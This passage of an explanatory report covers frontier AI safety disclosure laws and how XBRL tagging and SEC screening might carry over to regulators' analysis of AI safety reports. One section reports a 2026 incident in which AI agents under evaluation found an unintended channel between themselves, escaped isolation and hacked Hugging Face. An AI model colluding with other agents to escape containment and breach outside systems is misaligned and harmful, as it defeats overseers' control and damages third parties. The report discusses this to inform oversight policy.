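# Machine-readable disclosure and regulator data analysis for frontier AI safety reports

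## What do frontier AI developers report now, and what would change if the reports were data?

Machine-readable disclosure, also called structured disclosure, means filing a report as labelled data that software can process without a person interpreting the text. The best-known example is financial reporting. Companies listed in the United States attach standard labels to the figures in their financial statements, using a format called XBRL. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, then runs computer models over the filings to find ones that look wrong. Since 2025 a few governments have also required the companies that build the most advanced AI to report on the dangers their models might pose and how they address them. Those reports are mostly prose, in a format each company chooses.

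A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and falls under the laws written for them. When it releases a major model, it publishes a model report, which the industry usually calls a system card. The report covers the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Much of it describes evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do, with a defined set of tasks and a scoring rule.

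Some model reports run well past a hundred pages, and companies use different terms. In 2025, OpenAI graded dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels". To find out whether two companies' models are about equally good at helping someone make a pathogen, a regulator has to read both reports and work out which threshold in one corresponds to which in the other, if any does. The regulator also has to check whether the two scores came from the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same tools, and whether safeguards were on or off for each, and may not notice if one report leaves out the number of attempts.

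With labelled data, the official could start with a query that lists every biology evaluation, the attempts and tools reported for each, and any fields left blank. The results wouldn't settle whether two tests measure the same thing, but the official could use them to decide where to start reading.

### Three kinds of fault

What would the regulator be looking for? Mostly one of three things, and they call for different tools.

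The most mundane errors are clerical, such as typing 2025 for 2026 or giving 41% in a table and 14% in the text. Software catches many of these with validation rules, which are automatic tests that a filing must pass. A rule might check that a total equals the sum of its parts, or that an evaluation is dated no later than the release decision that relied on it.

Inconsistencies are harder to detect when the developer believes both statements. For example, one team may count a task as solved if the model manages it once in ten tries, while another averages over the tries. Or a company may promise outside testing before every release, but its model report describes outside testing of an earlier version of the model. Every number may be correct, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem. Somebody has to compare the documents using shared definitions, and then probably ask the company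 to explain the differences.

Deliberate misstatement means that the developer knows the statement is false or misleading. A careful developer can file false data that are consistent and pass every validation rule, so a regulator needs evidence the developer doesn't control, such as results from an independent tester, an auditor with access to internal records, a whistleblower, or a public accident. Running ten tests and deliberately publishing only the six most flattering results also counts, even though no number in the filing is wrong.

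A software flag doesn't show what caused a discrepancy. The 41% and 14% figures could differ because of a typo, two scoring methods or an attempt to hide a bad result. In all three cases, the regulator's first step is to ask the developer why they differ.

The answer matters legally because California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption probably covers a slip or confusion between two teams. But even if the developer acted in good faith, a contradiction is hard to defend as reasonable once a regulator has pointed it out and the developer has left it uncorrected. Cheap automatic checks may therefore matter more for putting developers on notice than for uncovering fraud directly.

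### Six sets of rules

Three American states, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly rich countries) and the US federal government have each set up some form of reporting. They differ in how much of the report format they prescribe and in who has to read the reports.

| Rules | Closest to fixed fields | Free text | Who receives it | Who must check it |
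|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release date, languages, output types; date of an incident; whether it involved internal use | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident descriptions | The public; the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, for incidents and internal-use summaries | The Office must review developers' incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | That office must review developers' incident reports |
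| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California | Close to California | The public, for the framework | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Documentation Form: size, computing power, energy use and similar | Safety framework and model report | The EU's AI Office; some items go to firms that build on the model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office has powers to check |
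| Hiroshima framework | 39 common questions | The answers | The public, through the OECD | Nobody |
| US voluntary framework | No published form | No published form | Federal officials, who get the model itself | Federal officials, if the developer agrees |

The second column contains no safety test results. Regulators have set a fixed format only for facts about the company or the product, and they let companies describe the risk itself in prose.

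### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It puts most of the duties on "large" developers, those whose corporate group took in more than $500 million the year before. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,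 or evading control.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages such risks. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capability, how it uses third parties, and how it handles risk from models it runs only in-house. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

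Developers must also produce a transparency report at or before the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. It has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The first five of these eleven items could go into data fields now, but they are the ones a safety regulator is least likely to worry about.

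According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. That describes what the act does more accurately than the legislature's findings at the start of the act, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A developer may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years.

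Developers send the state two kinds of confidential report, through a portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the governor's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

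The incident report is the nearest thing in the act to a form. It has four statutory items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

The four required items are one date, one yes-or-no answer and two free-text fields. They don't include the date of discovery, when the 15-day reporting period starts, so nobody could tell from them whether a report arrived on time. They also omit the model's name, so software could not link an incident to the model report for the same model. The portal can presumably ask for more than the statutory minimum. If it doesn't, adding these two fields would be more useful than most clever analysis.

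The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. No agency has to check the framework or the transparency report, which developers post on their own websites. From January 2027, the Office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information in it will be anonymized and aggregated, so outsiders can't use it to check a particular company's public account. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

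A false statement might show up as a conflict between a company's public model report and its confidential summary of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services holds the summaries and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but the attorney general enforces the act. The act lets the Office share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other agencies, but the summaries are not on the list of documents it may share, according to AGORA's copy. The attorney general may be able to get them another way. The drafters don't seem to have planned for routine comparison of the two documents.

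### Trust but verify

This design is called "trust but verify", a name that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom's office received before the legislature passed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how to carry it out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. They propose using the law to generate evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim.

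The part of the system that relies on trust is operating, but the part that verifies is less developed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They say the state is now choosing how detailed the frameworks should be and how to triage incident information, and that these choices will affect it for years. Their view is informed but not detached, because one of them joined Anthropic and another joined the Office of Emergency Services after finishing the work. File format is another choice to make early, because agencies find it much easier to ask for a field in the first year than to extract it from five years of PDFs.

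The first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, went badly. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards against high-risk hacking switched off. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state took the position that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report.

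A break-in at another company during a security test can be alarming without meeting the definition of a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, which must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

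A better form would not have helped, because no filing was due. The same limit applies to the data analysis and screening discussed below, since software can only examine what the law requires companies to submit.

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to widen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as a revival of parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That month he also signed SB 813, which sets out how independent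 organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A California State Assembly committee's bill analysis describes a state commission that would publish standards and procedures for auditors, though the final text may differ. If the commission starts work, it would be well placed to set a common reporting format.

In November, the state's experts recommended that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the reporting duties described above are still those in the 2025 act.

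### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including the list of items in the transparency report and the four items in the incident report. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Where the two laws differ, New York's is usually stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A developer that wants to submit its internal-risk summaries on a schedule other than quarterly needs the regulator's agreement. The regulator may pass those summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, which closes the gap in the California text. Penalties are up to $1 million for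 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long collected structured filings from them. Large developers fund the office in proportional shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement's listed contents are business names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section, also requires developers to file the statement in the form and manner the office prescribes and to include all the information the office requires.

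A broad reading of that wording would let New York ask for structured safety data by regulation, without new legislation. A developer's lawyer would argue that a clause about owners and addresses can't create a duty to file test results. But the office also has rulemaking power, and this text gives a regulator who wants data more room than any other text here. The developer would have to renew the statement every two years and whenever its information changes materially. That is slow compared with the pace of model releases, unless a new model counts as a material change.

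Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which adds third-party audits, on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) calls it the third piece of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, with California supplying transparency and New York an oversight office. Apart from the audits, the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This overlap helps structured reporting because a data standard has to start with agreed definitions.

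NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check each company yearly against the company's own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, and a regulator can't tell from two clean audits which company is safer. Still, auditors see evidence that readers of a model report don't, and detecting deliberate misstatement requires that kind of evidence. New York also had an audit clause but dropped it during negotiations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that State Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would restore a version of it. Each year, a verifier would report, among other things, whether anything the developer has told the public or the government about catastrophic risk is inconsistent with the verifier's own findings. No enacted state law states a duty to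 look for contradictions as directly.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and defends their light touch. He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts them as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Bailey's point is also a fair argument against fixed fields, since prose can mention a new danger that a form doesn't cover. A form that an agency drew up in 2023 would have had no field for agents that break out of a test, so a company could have completed it without mentioning them.

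### Europe, the OECD and Washington

The European Union splits its reporting in two. Its AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, with entries such as the number of parameters, the types of input and output, the training data, the computing power and the energy use. The form marks which items are for the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator), which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities get their items only on request.

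The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A signatory sends the AI Office a safety framework and, for each such model, a safety and security model report covering its risk analysis, evaluations, safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The report is a prose argument, longer and more candid than the public version because the regulator receives it in confidence. Independent outside evaluators must take part, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Commission can demand further information and run its own evaluations, and it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A provider can therefore be fined for careless inconsistency, much as in California and New York, which exempt an honest misstatement only if it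 was also reasonable.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the act's definition of a "serious incident" fits the Hugging Face hack badly, because Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure and harm to "property" seems to mean harm to physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines recognize the mismatch. The Code adds a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches to get around this, with a five-day reporting deadline.

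The OECD runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary commitments on advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed to in 2023. Companies all answer the same 39 questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Readers can easily compare two companies' replies to the same question side by side, which they can't do with system cards. But the replies are free text, so a validation rule won't detect that one company describes its testing in general terms while another gives specifics, even though a reader would notice.

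The US federal arrangement is barely a reporting system. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to let federal officials examine new models for 30 days before release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. Participation is voluntary, but access to the model lets officials run the tests themselves and check the developer's numbers, which they could not do from a filing alone.

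### What a regulator could do with data

One objection to structured filing is that there are only a few frontier developers. The SEC needs software because thousands of companies file with it. A state office with a dozen competent staff could read every model report published in a year, and would probably learn more from reading them than from a spreadsheet.

This is a good objection, and probably right for a single report, but it gets weaker as the number of documents grows. When a developer changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version. It also files model reports with each release, summaries of internal risk every quarter, and incident reports as incidents occur. California and New York will soon receive separate reports of the same incidents, with the same four items but different deadlines. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential AI reports with other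 states over a platform that financial regulators already use, and an agency with both versions could check one against the other. Most people can remember two documents well enough to compare them, but not forty, and it is easy to forget what a company promised in March by the time its model report comes out in November.

Labels would also make omissions visible. Readers of a long, fluent report tend to overlook missing information, but an empty field for "number of attempts" or "version tested" is hard to miss. The developer would have to fill it in, explain why it is empty or leave it blank.

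Filing AI safety reports as data might help a regulator catch what it now misses. Listed companies in the United States have had to file tagged accounts since 2009, and SEC staff check them for errors and fraud, so there is a record to learn from. But a regulator could still miss a hack that nobody had to report or false figures that are consistent with each other, and each AI company defines its own thresholds.

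## How does XBRL turn a financial statement into data?

XBRL stands for eXtensible Business Reporting Language. Its standard labels are called tags. Suppose a balance sheet headed "in millions of dollars" shows total assets of 500 at the end of 2025. A person can see from the page that the figure is $500 million and which company and date it refers to. Software that finds only "500" can't determine any of this, so the company attaches the missing information to the number.

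| Part of the tagged fact | In this example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Assets | Matching the figure with the same item in other filings |
| Company | An identification number from the SEC | Telling apart companies with similar names |
| Period | December 31, 2025 | Separating this year's figure from last year's in the next column |
| Unit | US dollars | Keeping dollars apart from euros, or from numbers of shares |
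| Scale | 6 | Multiplying the printed 500 by 10^6 |
| Precision | To the nearest million | Allowing for rounding when software checks a sum |

The database stores the number 500,000,000 with its tag, company, date, unit and precision. Anyone can then look up the total assets of every listed company on that date and get a single column of numbers.

The checks depend on the precision of each figure. In a statement rounded to the nearest million dollars, two items of $10.4 million each appear as 10 and 10, but their total of $20.8 million appears as 21. A rule that required exact sums would flag this correct statement as an error.

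Some facts need a label in addition to their tag. Say a company has revenue of 90, of which 60 comes from phones and 30 from services. It uses the tag "Revenues" for all three figures and adds a label to the second and third to show which business segment each belongs to. In XBRL, this breakdown is called a dimension. Without dimensions, the official list of tags would need a separate entry for every product line of every company. According to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024), companies may put their own names in these extra labels, such as "AbcSegmentMember" for a segment, but not in the tag for a dollar amount, such as "AcquisitionOfDefCo".

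Tags can also mark text. A company can tag a whole note to its accounts as one block, then tag the individual amounts inside it. Software can find the block and compare it with last year's, though it can't check a paragraph the way it checks a sum.

Companies originally wrote their accounts as an ordinary web page, tagged a copy, and filed the copy as a separate exhibit, so the two versions could be inconsistent. With Inline XBRL, the company puts the tags inside the web page, where a browser doesn't display them. The same document shows an investor "500" and gives software everything in the table above.

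### The taxonomy

The dictionary of tags is called a taxonomy. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets American accounting standards, publishes the main one and updates it every year. EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, has accepted the 2026 version since March (XBRL International, 2026).

Each entry in the taxonomy defines a tag and specifies what type of value it takes, whether it applies to a single date or a stretch of time, and whether an amount is normally a debit or a credit. The taxonomy also sets out how tags add up. In each calculation, a component has a weight of 1 if it adds to the total or −1 if it subtracts from it.

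Take a company that receives 100 in cash and pays out 40. The printed statement shows the payment in brackets, as (40), which is how accountants write a negative number. But the tag for payments already means money going out, so the company should enter a positive 40. The weight of −1 does the subtraction:

100 × 1 + 40 × (−1) = 60

If an employee copies the brackets and enters −40, the two minus signs cancel:

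100 × 1 + (−40) × (−1) = 140

The company has reported net cash of 60, which is off by 80, even though every number on the printed page is right. Companies often made this mistake in the early years of tagging.

These relations only connect figures with the same dimensions, so they can't be used to check whether 60 from phones and 30 from services add up to total revenue of 90. That check requires a separate validation rule.

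### Why accounts can be checked this way

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what is left for the owners (equity). Assets must equal liabilities plus equity. If a company reports assets of 500, liabilities of 300 and equity of 200, the filing passes this check, because 300 + 200 = 500. If someone enters equity as 20, the filing fails it, because the sum is 320 instead of 500.

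The failed check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong, so a person still has to find the error. The gap of 180 is a clue, because dropping a zero or swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

The check works because of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a company records every transaction in at least two places. Borrowing 100 raises both its cash and its debts by 100. Spending 40 of that on a machine lowers cash by 40 and raises equipment by 40. The financial statements also overlap: profit on the income statement counts toward equity on the balance sheet, and the change in cash on the cash flow statement has to match the change between two balance sheets. A mistyped figure will therefore probably be inconsistent with another.

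A made-up sale can pass this check if it is recorded on both sides of the balance sheet. A fictitious sale of 50 on credit adds 50 to what customers owe the company and, ignoring tax, 50 to its profit and therefore its equity. The balance sheet now has assets of 550, liabilities of 300 and equity of 250, so it still balances. The check is very good at catching slips but close to useless against competent fraud, which is one reason the SEC also screens filings statistically.

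AI developers have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping, so a score of 41% on a biology test doesn't have to match any other figure in a model report unless the form requires overlapping facts. For example, a form could require the number of tasks attempted, the number solved and the percentage. That would catch a typing error but not a badly run test.

### From fixed forms to joint standards

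The SEC started with XML, a general format for labelled data that is simpler than XBRL and suits standard forms. According to its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026), it adopted rules in 2005 that required certain disclosures in XML. The filer can usually type the answers into a web page, and EDGAR converts them. XML would be enough for California's incident report for AI developers, which has four fixed items. Financial statements need a more elaborate format because a bank and an airline report different things, and each has to choose the tags that fit.

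The SEC mandated XBRL in 2009, after a voluntary trial. It phased in the requirement by company size, starting with the 500 largest that June, as NC State University's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* describes. Other large companies followed in 2010 and the rest in 2011. The SEC at first required companies to tag each note only as a block of text, and later required them to tag the amounts inside it. It also limited companies' legal liability for tagging mistakes at the start, then gradually withdrew that protection.

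In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL and again phased it in. The largest companies using American accounting rules had to comply from June 2019, the next group from June 2020 and everyone else from June 2021.

Tagging now goes well beyond the financial statements. The SEC counted 55 forms, schedules and statements containing disclosures under the main corporate reporting provisions of the securities laws. In June 2026, 43 of them required some machine-readable data, though the amount varied widely.

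Congress tried to extend the approach across financial regulation with the Financial Data Transparency Act of December 2022. The act required nine federal agencies, including the SEC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, to agree on common data standards. They proposed a rule in August 2024, received more than 150 comment letters, and published the final rule on June 25, 2026, according to the FHFA's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards Final Rule* (2026). It took effect on October 1, but the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) states that it changes no reporting requirement until the agencies take further action. FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* reports that the agencies have two years to do so, and that a consultant who works with them warned that some might act slowly.

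Much of the rule concerns identifiers for things like dates, places and currencies. The most important is probably the legal entity identifier, a 20-character company code that regulators around the world recognize. Without a shared identifier, an agency combining its records with another agency's has to guess whether two similar names belong to the same company. AI regulators will face this problem with models as well as companies, since developers often release several versions under nearly the same name.

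### Tagging errors

A company's tagged data can be wrong even when its printed accounts are correct. Before tagging became mandatory, researchers at North Carolina State University examined the 22 American companies that, in 2006, were the first to volunteer relatively complete tagged annual reports. Almost all companies at the time prepared their statements in the usual way and then tagged them by hand, an extra step that the Journal of Accountancy article on the research identifies as a significant source of errors. According to NC State University, the researchers also worried that people using analysis software wouldn't notice the mistakes. For example, an investor who downloads only averages may never see a negative revenue figure that they would question on a printed page.

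The first mandatory filings weren't much better. In *Does it add up?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) checked the filings of the first 400 large companies and found that a quarter contained at least one reported total that didn't match the sum of its parts. The main cause was confusion over debits and credits, as with the payment of 40. These were among the largest companies in the country, with professional accountants and audited statements, so the errors are better evidence that tagging was hard to learn than that the companies' bookkeeping was poor.

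SEC staff found similar problems in annual reports from early 2011. *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2011) describes companies that reported negative revenue, and slightly more that reported issuing a negative number of shares. Other companies used the wrong units, or tagged amounts such as "25 cents" only as text, so software couldn't use them as numbers.

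Companies supply their own list of which figures add up to which, and in 2011 some were found to have left out much or all of it. EDGAR raised no error because it wasn't yet checking for omissions. This matters for anyone designing a new system, because a company that declared no sums couldn't fail a check of them. Three years later the SEC was still writing to finance chiefs to remind them that the list was required, according to FEI Daily.

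Scale errors are simpler and can be much larger. If a company prints 123 in a table headed "in millions" but sets the scale to thousands, the database records $123,000 instead of $123 million. If the company makes the same mistake throughout, the totals still add up because every figure is too small by the same factor. To catch this, XBRL US, a non-profit that promotes the standard, has a rule that flags larger listed companies whose balance sheets contain no value above $1 million. Its sample warning is for a company with total assets of $123,000, which is possible in theory but would be very unusual for a larger listed company.

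Estimates of how common these errors are vary by source. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* gives 2014 figures from Calcbench, a financial data company, which found wrong signs in about half of filings and scale errors in 8% to 12%. But in early 2015 one of Calcbench's founders told Compliance Week that scale errors were the most common problem. Neither figure is comparable with the error rate of a quarter that Debreceny and colleagues found, because they tested only sums, and only at the largest companies.

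XBRL US and the leading companies that prepare filings set up a Data Quality Committee, which has produced better evidence of improvement. The committee writes validation rules that anyone can run for free before filing. One rule, *Negative Values With No Dimensions* (XBRL US, 2016), checks a list of tags that should never be negative when they stand for a company-wide figure. It ignores breakdowns, where a negative can be correct, for example in a line that removes sales between two segments of the same company. Another rule looks for calculations in which a company has made a total a component of one of its own parts.

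The first rules took effect in January 2016. Errors of the kinds they covered were 64% lower that quarter than in the first quarter of 2015, according to XBRL International's *DQC Validation Rules Improve Accuracy*. The organization has an interest in good news about XBRL, and companies were gaining experience anyway. But such a large fall in one year suggests that many filers were willing to correct mistakes once they had a way to find them.

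XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reported that around 2020 the committee still found at least one error in 34% of the most recent filings. A filing can contain thousands of tagged facts and is counted if even one is wrong, so the figure doesn't show that a third of filings were unusable. The committee also keeps adding rules that catch new kinds of error, so the figure doesn't show that quality had stalled. XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* lists eight more checks that opened for public comment on December 1, 2026.

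The SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* (September 2023) gives examples of comments that SEC staff might send to companies. One concerns a company whose number of shares differs materially between the cover page and the balance sheet, apparently because it gave one in full and the other in thousands. A rule to catch this error has to allow for small differences. A 2% difference could easily be real, because the cover page uses a later date and the company may have issued shares in between. A thousandfold difference is almost certainly an error.

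Another comment is about a company that tags the same income statement line differently from one year to the next. Each year's filing could pass every check on its own, but anyone who follows the original tag over time would see the item vanish. The letter also warns that EDGAR's acceptance of a filing doesn't mean the filing is complete or complies with the rules. Thomson Reuters reported that Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, suggested that the agency could consider requiring auditors to verify more tags.

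### Custom tags

The SEC lets a company create its own tag, called a custom tag or extension, only if no appropriate tag exists in the standard taxonomy. For example, a company might need one to report a one-off payment from a foreign government that had seized its mine. It can't create one just because it dislikes the wording of a standard label.

A custom tag lets the company report the payment accurately instead of forcing it into a category where it doesn't belong. The company can also include the tag in its calculations, so software can still check that the income statement adds up. But custom tags make companies harder to compare. If another mining company has a similar payment and creates a different tag for it, a search for either tag will miss the other company's payment. The SEC staff discourage custom tables and dimensions for the same reason.

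In their 2011 review, SEC staff found companies creating custom tags even when a standard tag was available. They warned companies not to do this just to make the tagged version look like the printed page. Staff can now use an in-house viewer called iView to pick out every disclosure with a custom tag, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

Custom tags, which companies create themselves, have slowly become less common. Compliance Week reported that they made up about 20% of tags in 2014 and 19% in 2016. The SEC's own analysis, summarized by XBRL US (2025), put them at 18% in 2023 and, after fifteen years of annual updates, 17% in 2024, with the lowest rate, 16%, among larger companies. The two sources may have used slightly different methods.

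Some custom tagging is healthy, since a rate of zero would probably mean that companies were using standard tags for unusual facts that don't fit them. But accounting has an official rulebook and a profession trained to use it. AI developers don't yet agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, so their reports will probably have a much higher share of custom tags under a first taxonomy, at least in the sections on risk.

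### Stopping errors before they get in

If EDGAR finds an XBRL error in a main document that uses Inline XBRL, it suspends the whole submission until the company fixes the error. If the error is in a separate XBRL exhibit, EDGAR generally removes the exhibit and accepts the rest, and the company has to file a correction. For less serious problems, EDGAR sends a warning and accepts the data.

Filing fees are the clearest case of automatic checking at this stage. When companies register securities for sale, they pay the SEC a fee based on the dollar value they plan to sell. If a company registers a million shares at up to $20 each, it is offering up to $20 million of stock, and at an illustrative rate of $150 per million dollars it owes $3,000.

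SEC staff used to do the arithmetic for filing fees by hand, according to Gensler (2021), then the agency's chair. Companies didn't always report the numbers behind the fee, so staff had trouble tracing mistakes. In 2020 they reviewed about 610 filings with fee information errors, according to *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions*, by the filing company Toppan Merrill. A rule the SEC adopted in 2021 made companies tag the components of the calculation. It applied to the largest companies from July 31, 2024, and to everyone else a year later, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Filing Fees* page.

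At first, EDGAR generally sent only warnings about faulty fee data. The SEC planned to start suspending filings around November 2025, but the change came on March 16, 2026, according to its *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026). Some faults still produce only a warning. Under the technical guide, EDGAR suspends filings that break rules worded with "must", but if a filing breaks only rules worded with "should", EDGAR accepts the fee exhibit and sends a warning.

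The SEC also built a free online tool that does the calculation and generally shows errors before the company submits anything. Companies that prepare the data with other software see the errors only after they submit, although they can send a test filing first.

Fees suit automatic checking because the SEC can calculate the correct fee itself. It sets the rate and multiplies it by the amount and price the company supplies. EDGAR can also compare the registration number in the fee table with the one at the top of the filing, and reject the filing if they differ. The SEC can't calculate revenue this way because it learns the figure only from the company. A state AI office would also rely on companies for most of its information, though it could check a few things itself. For example, it could check whether an incident report arrived on time if the form included the discovery date, which it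 currently lacks.

The fee check also depends on earlier filings. If a company refers back to a previous registration whose fee information it filed in the older, untagged format, EDGAR sends a notice that the verification will be manual.

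## How does the SEC screen filings for accounting anomalies?

The SEC also has to compare companies with each other and with their own past, because validation rules don't catch a carefully recorded fake sale. Anomaly screening ranks filings by how far they depart from what a model or peer group predicts, so staff can look at the most unusual ones.

SEC staff can't examine every filing closely. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025), just under 300 employees review the disclosures of more than 7,400 companies. The law requires them to review each company's financial statements at least once every three years. That is about 2,500 reviews a year, or eight per employee, and they also review documents for share offerings and mergers. They can review a company more often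 if it seems risky, and screening is one way to identify such companies.

### Profit without cash

The SEC's best-known screening model starts from accruals, the part of reported profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid in the period. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in January, the company counts the sale in December's profit although no cash has arrived. Accruals can also be negative. A company that bought a machine three years ago still deducts part of the cost from this year's profit, as depreciation, though it pays nothing this year.

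Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but managers have to estimate many of them, such as losses from customers who will never pay. A manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose an optimistic estimate. Earnings management means using accounting choices, lawful or not, to make profits look the way managers want.

The textbook chapter *Earnings management* describes how Bausch & Lomb's contact lens division sold distributors large quantities of lenses less than two weeks before the company's 1993 financial year ended. Some employees had given distributors unauthorized rights to return the lenses, so the company should not have counted those sales in that year's revenue. Without the return rights, the same shipments might have been lawful. In both cases, the accounts would show revenue and customers' unpaid bills rising together, with little cash coming in.

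An invented credit sale leaves the same trace, because it raises profit without bringing in any cash.

### The Jones model

High accruals don't mean much by themselves, since a fast-growing company will naturally have more unpaid bills than a shrinking one. Accounting researchers therefore predict how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and study the difference. Most start from a model that the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published in 1991. A common version, the modified Jones model, has this form:

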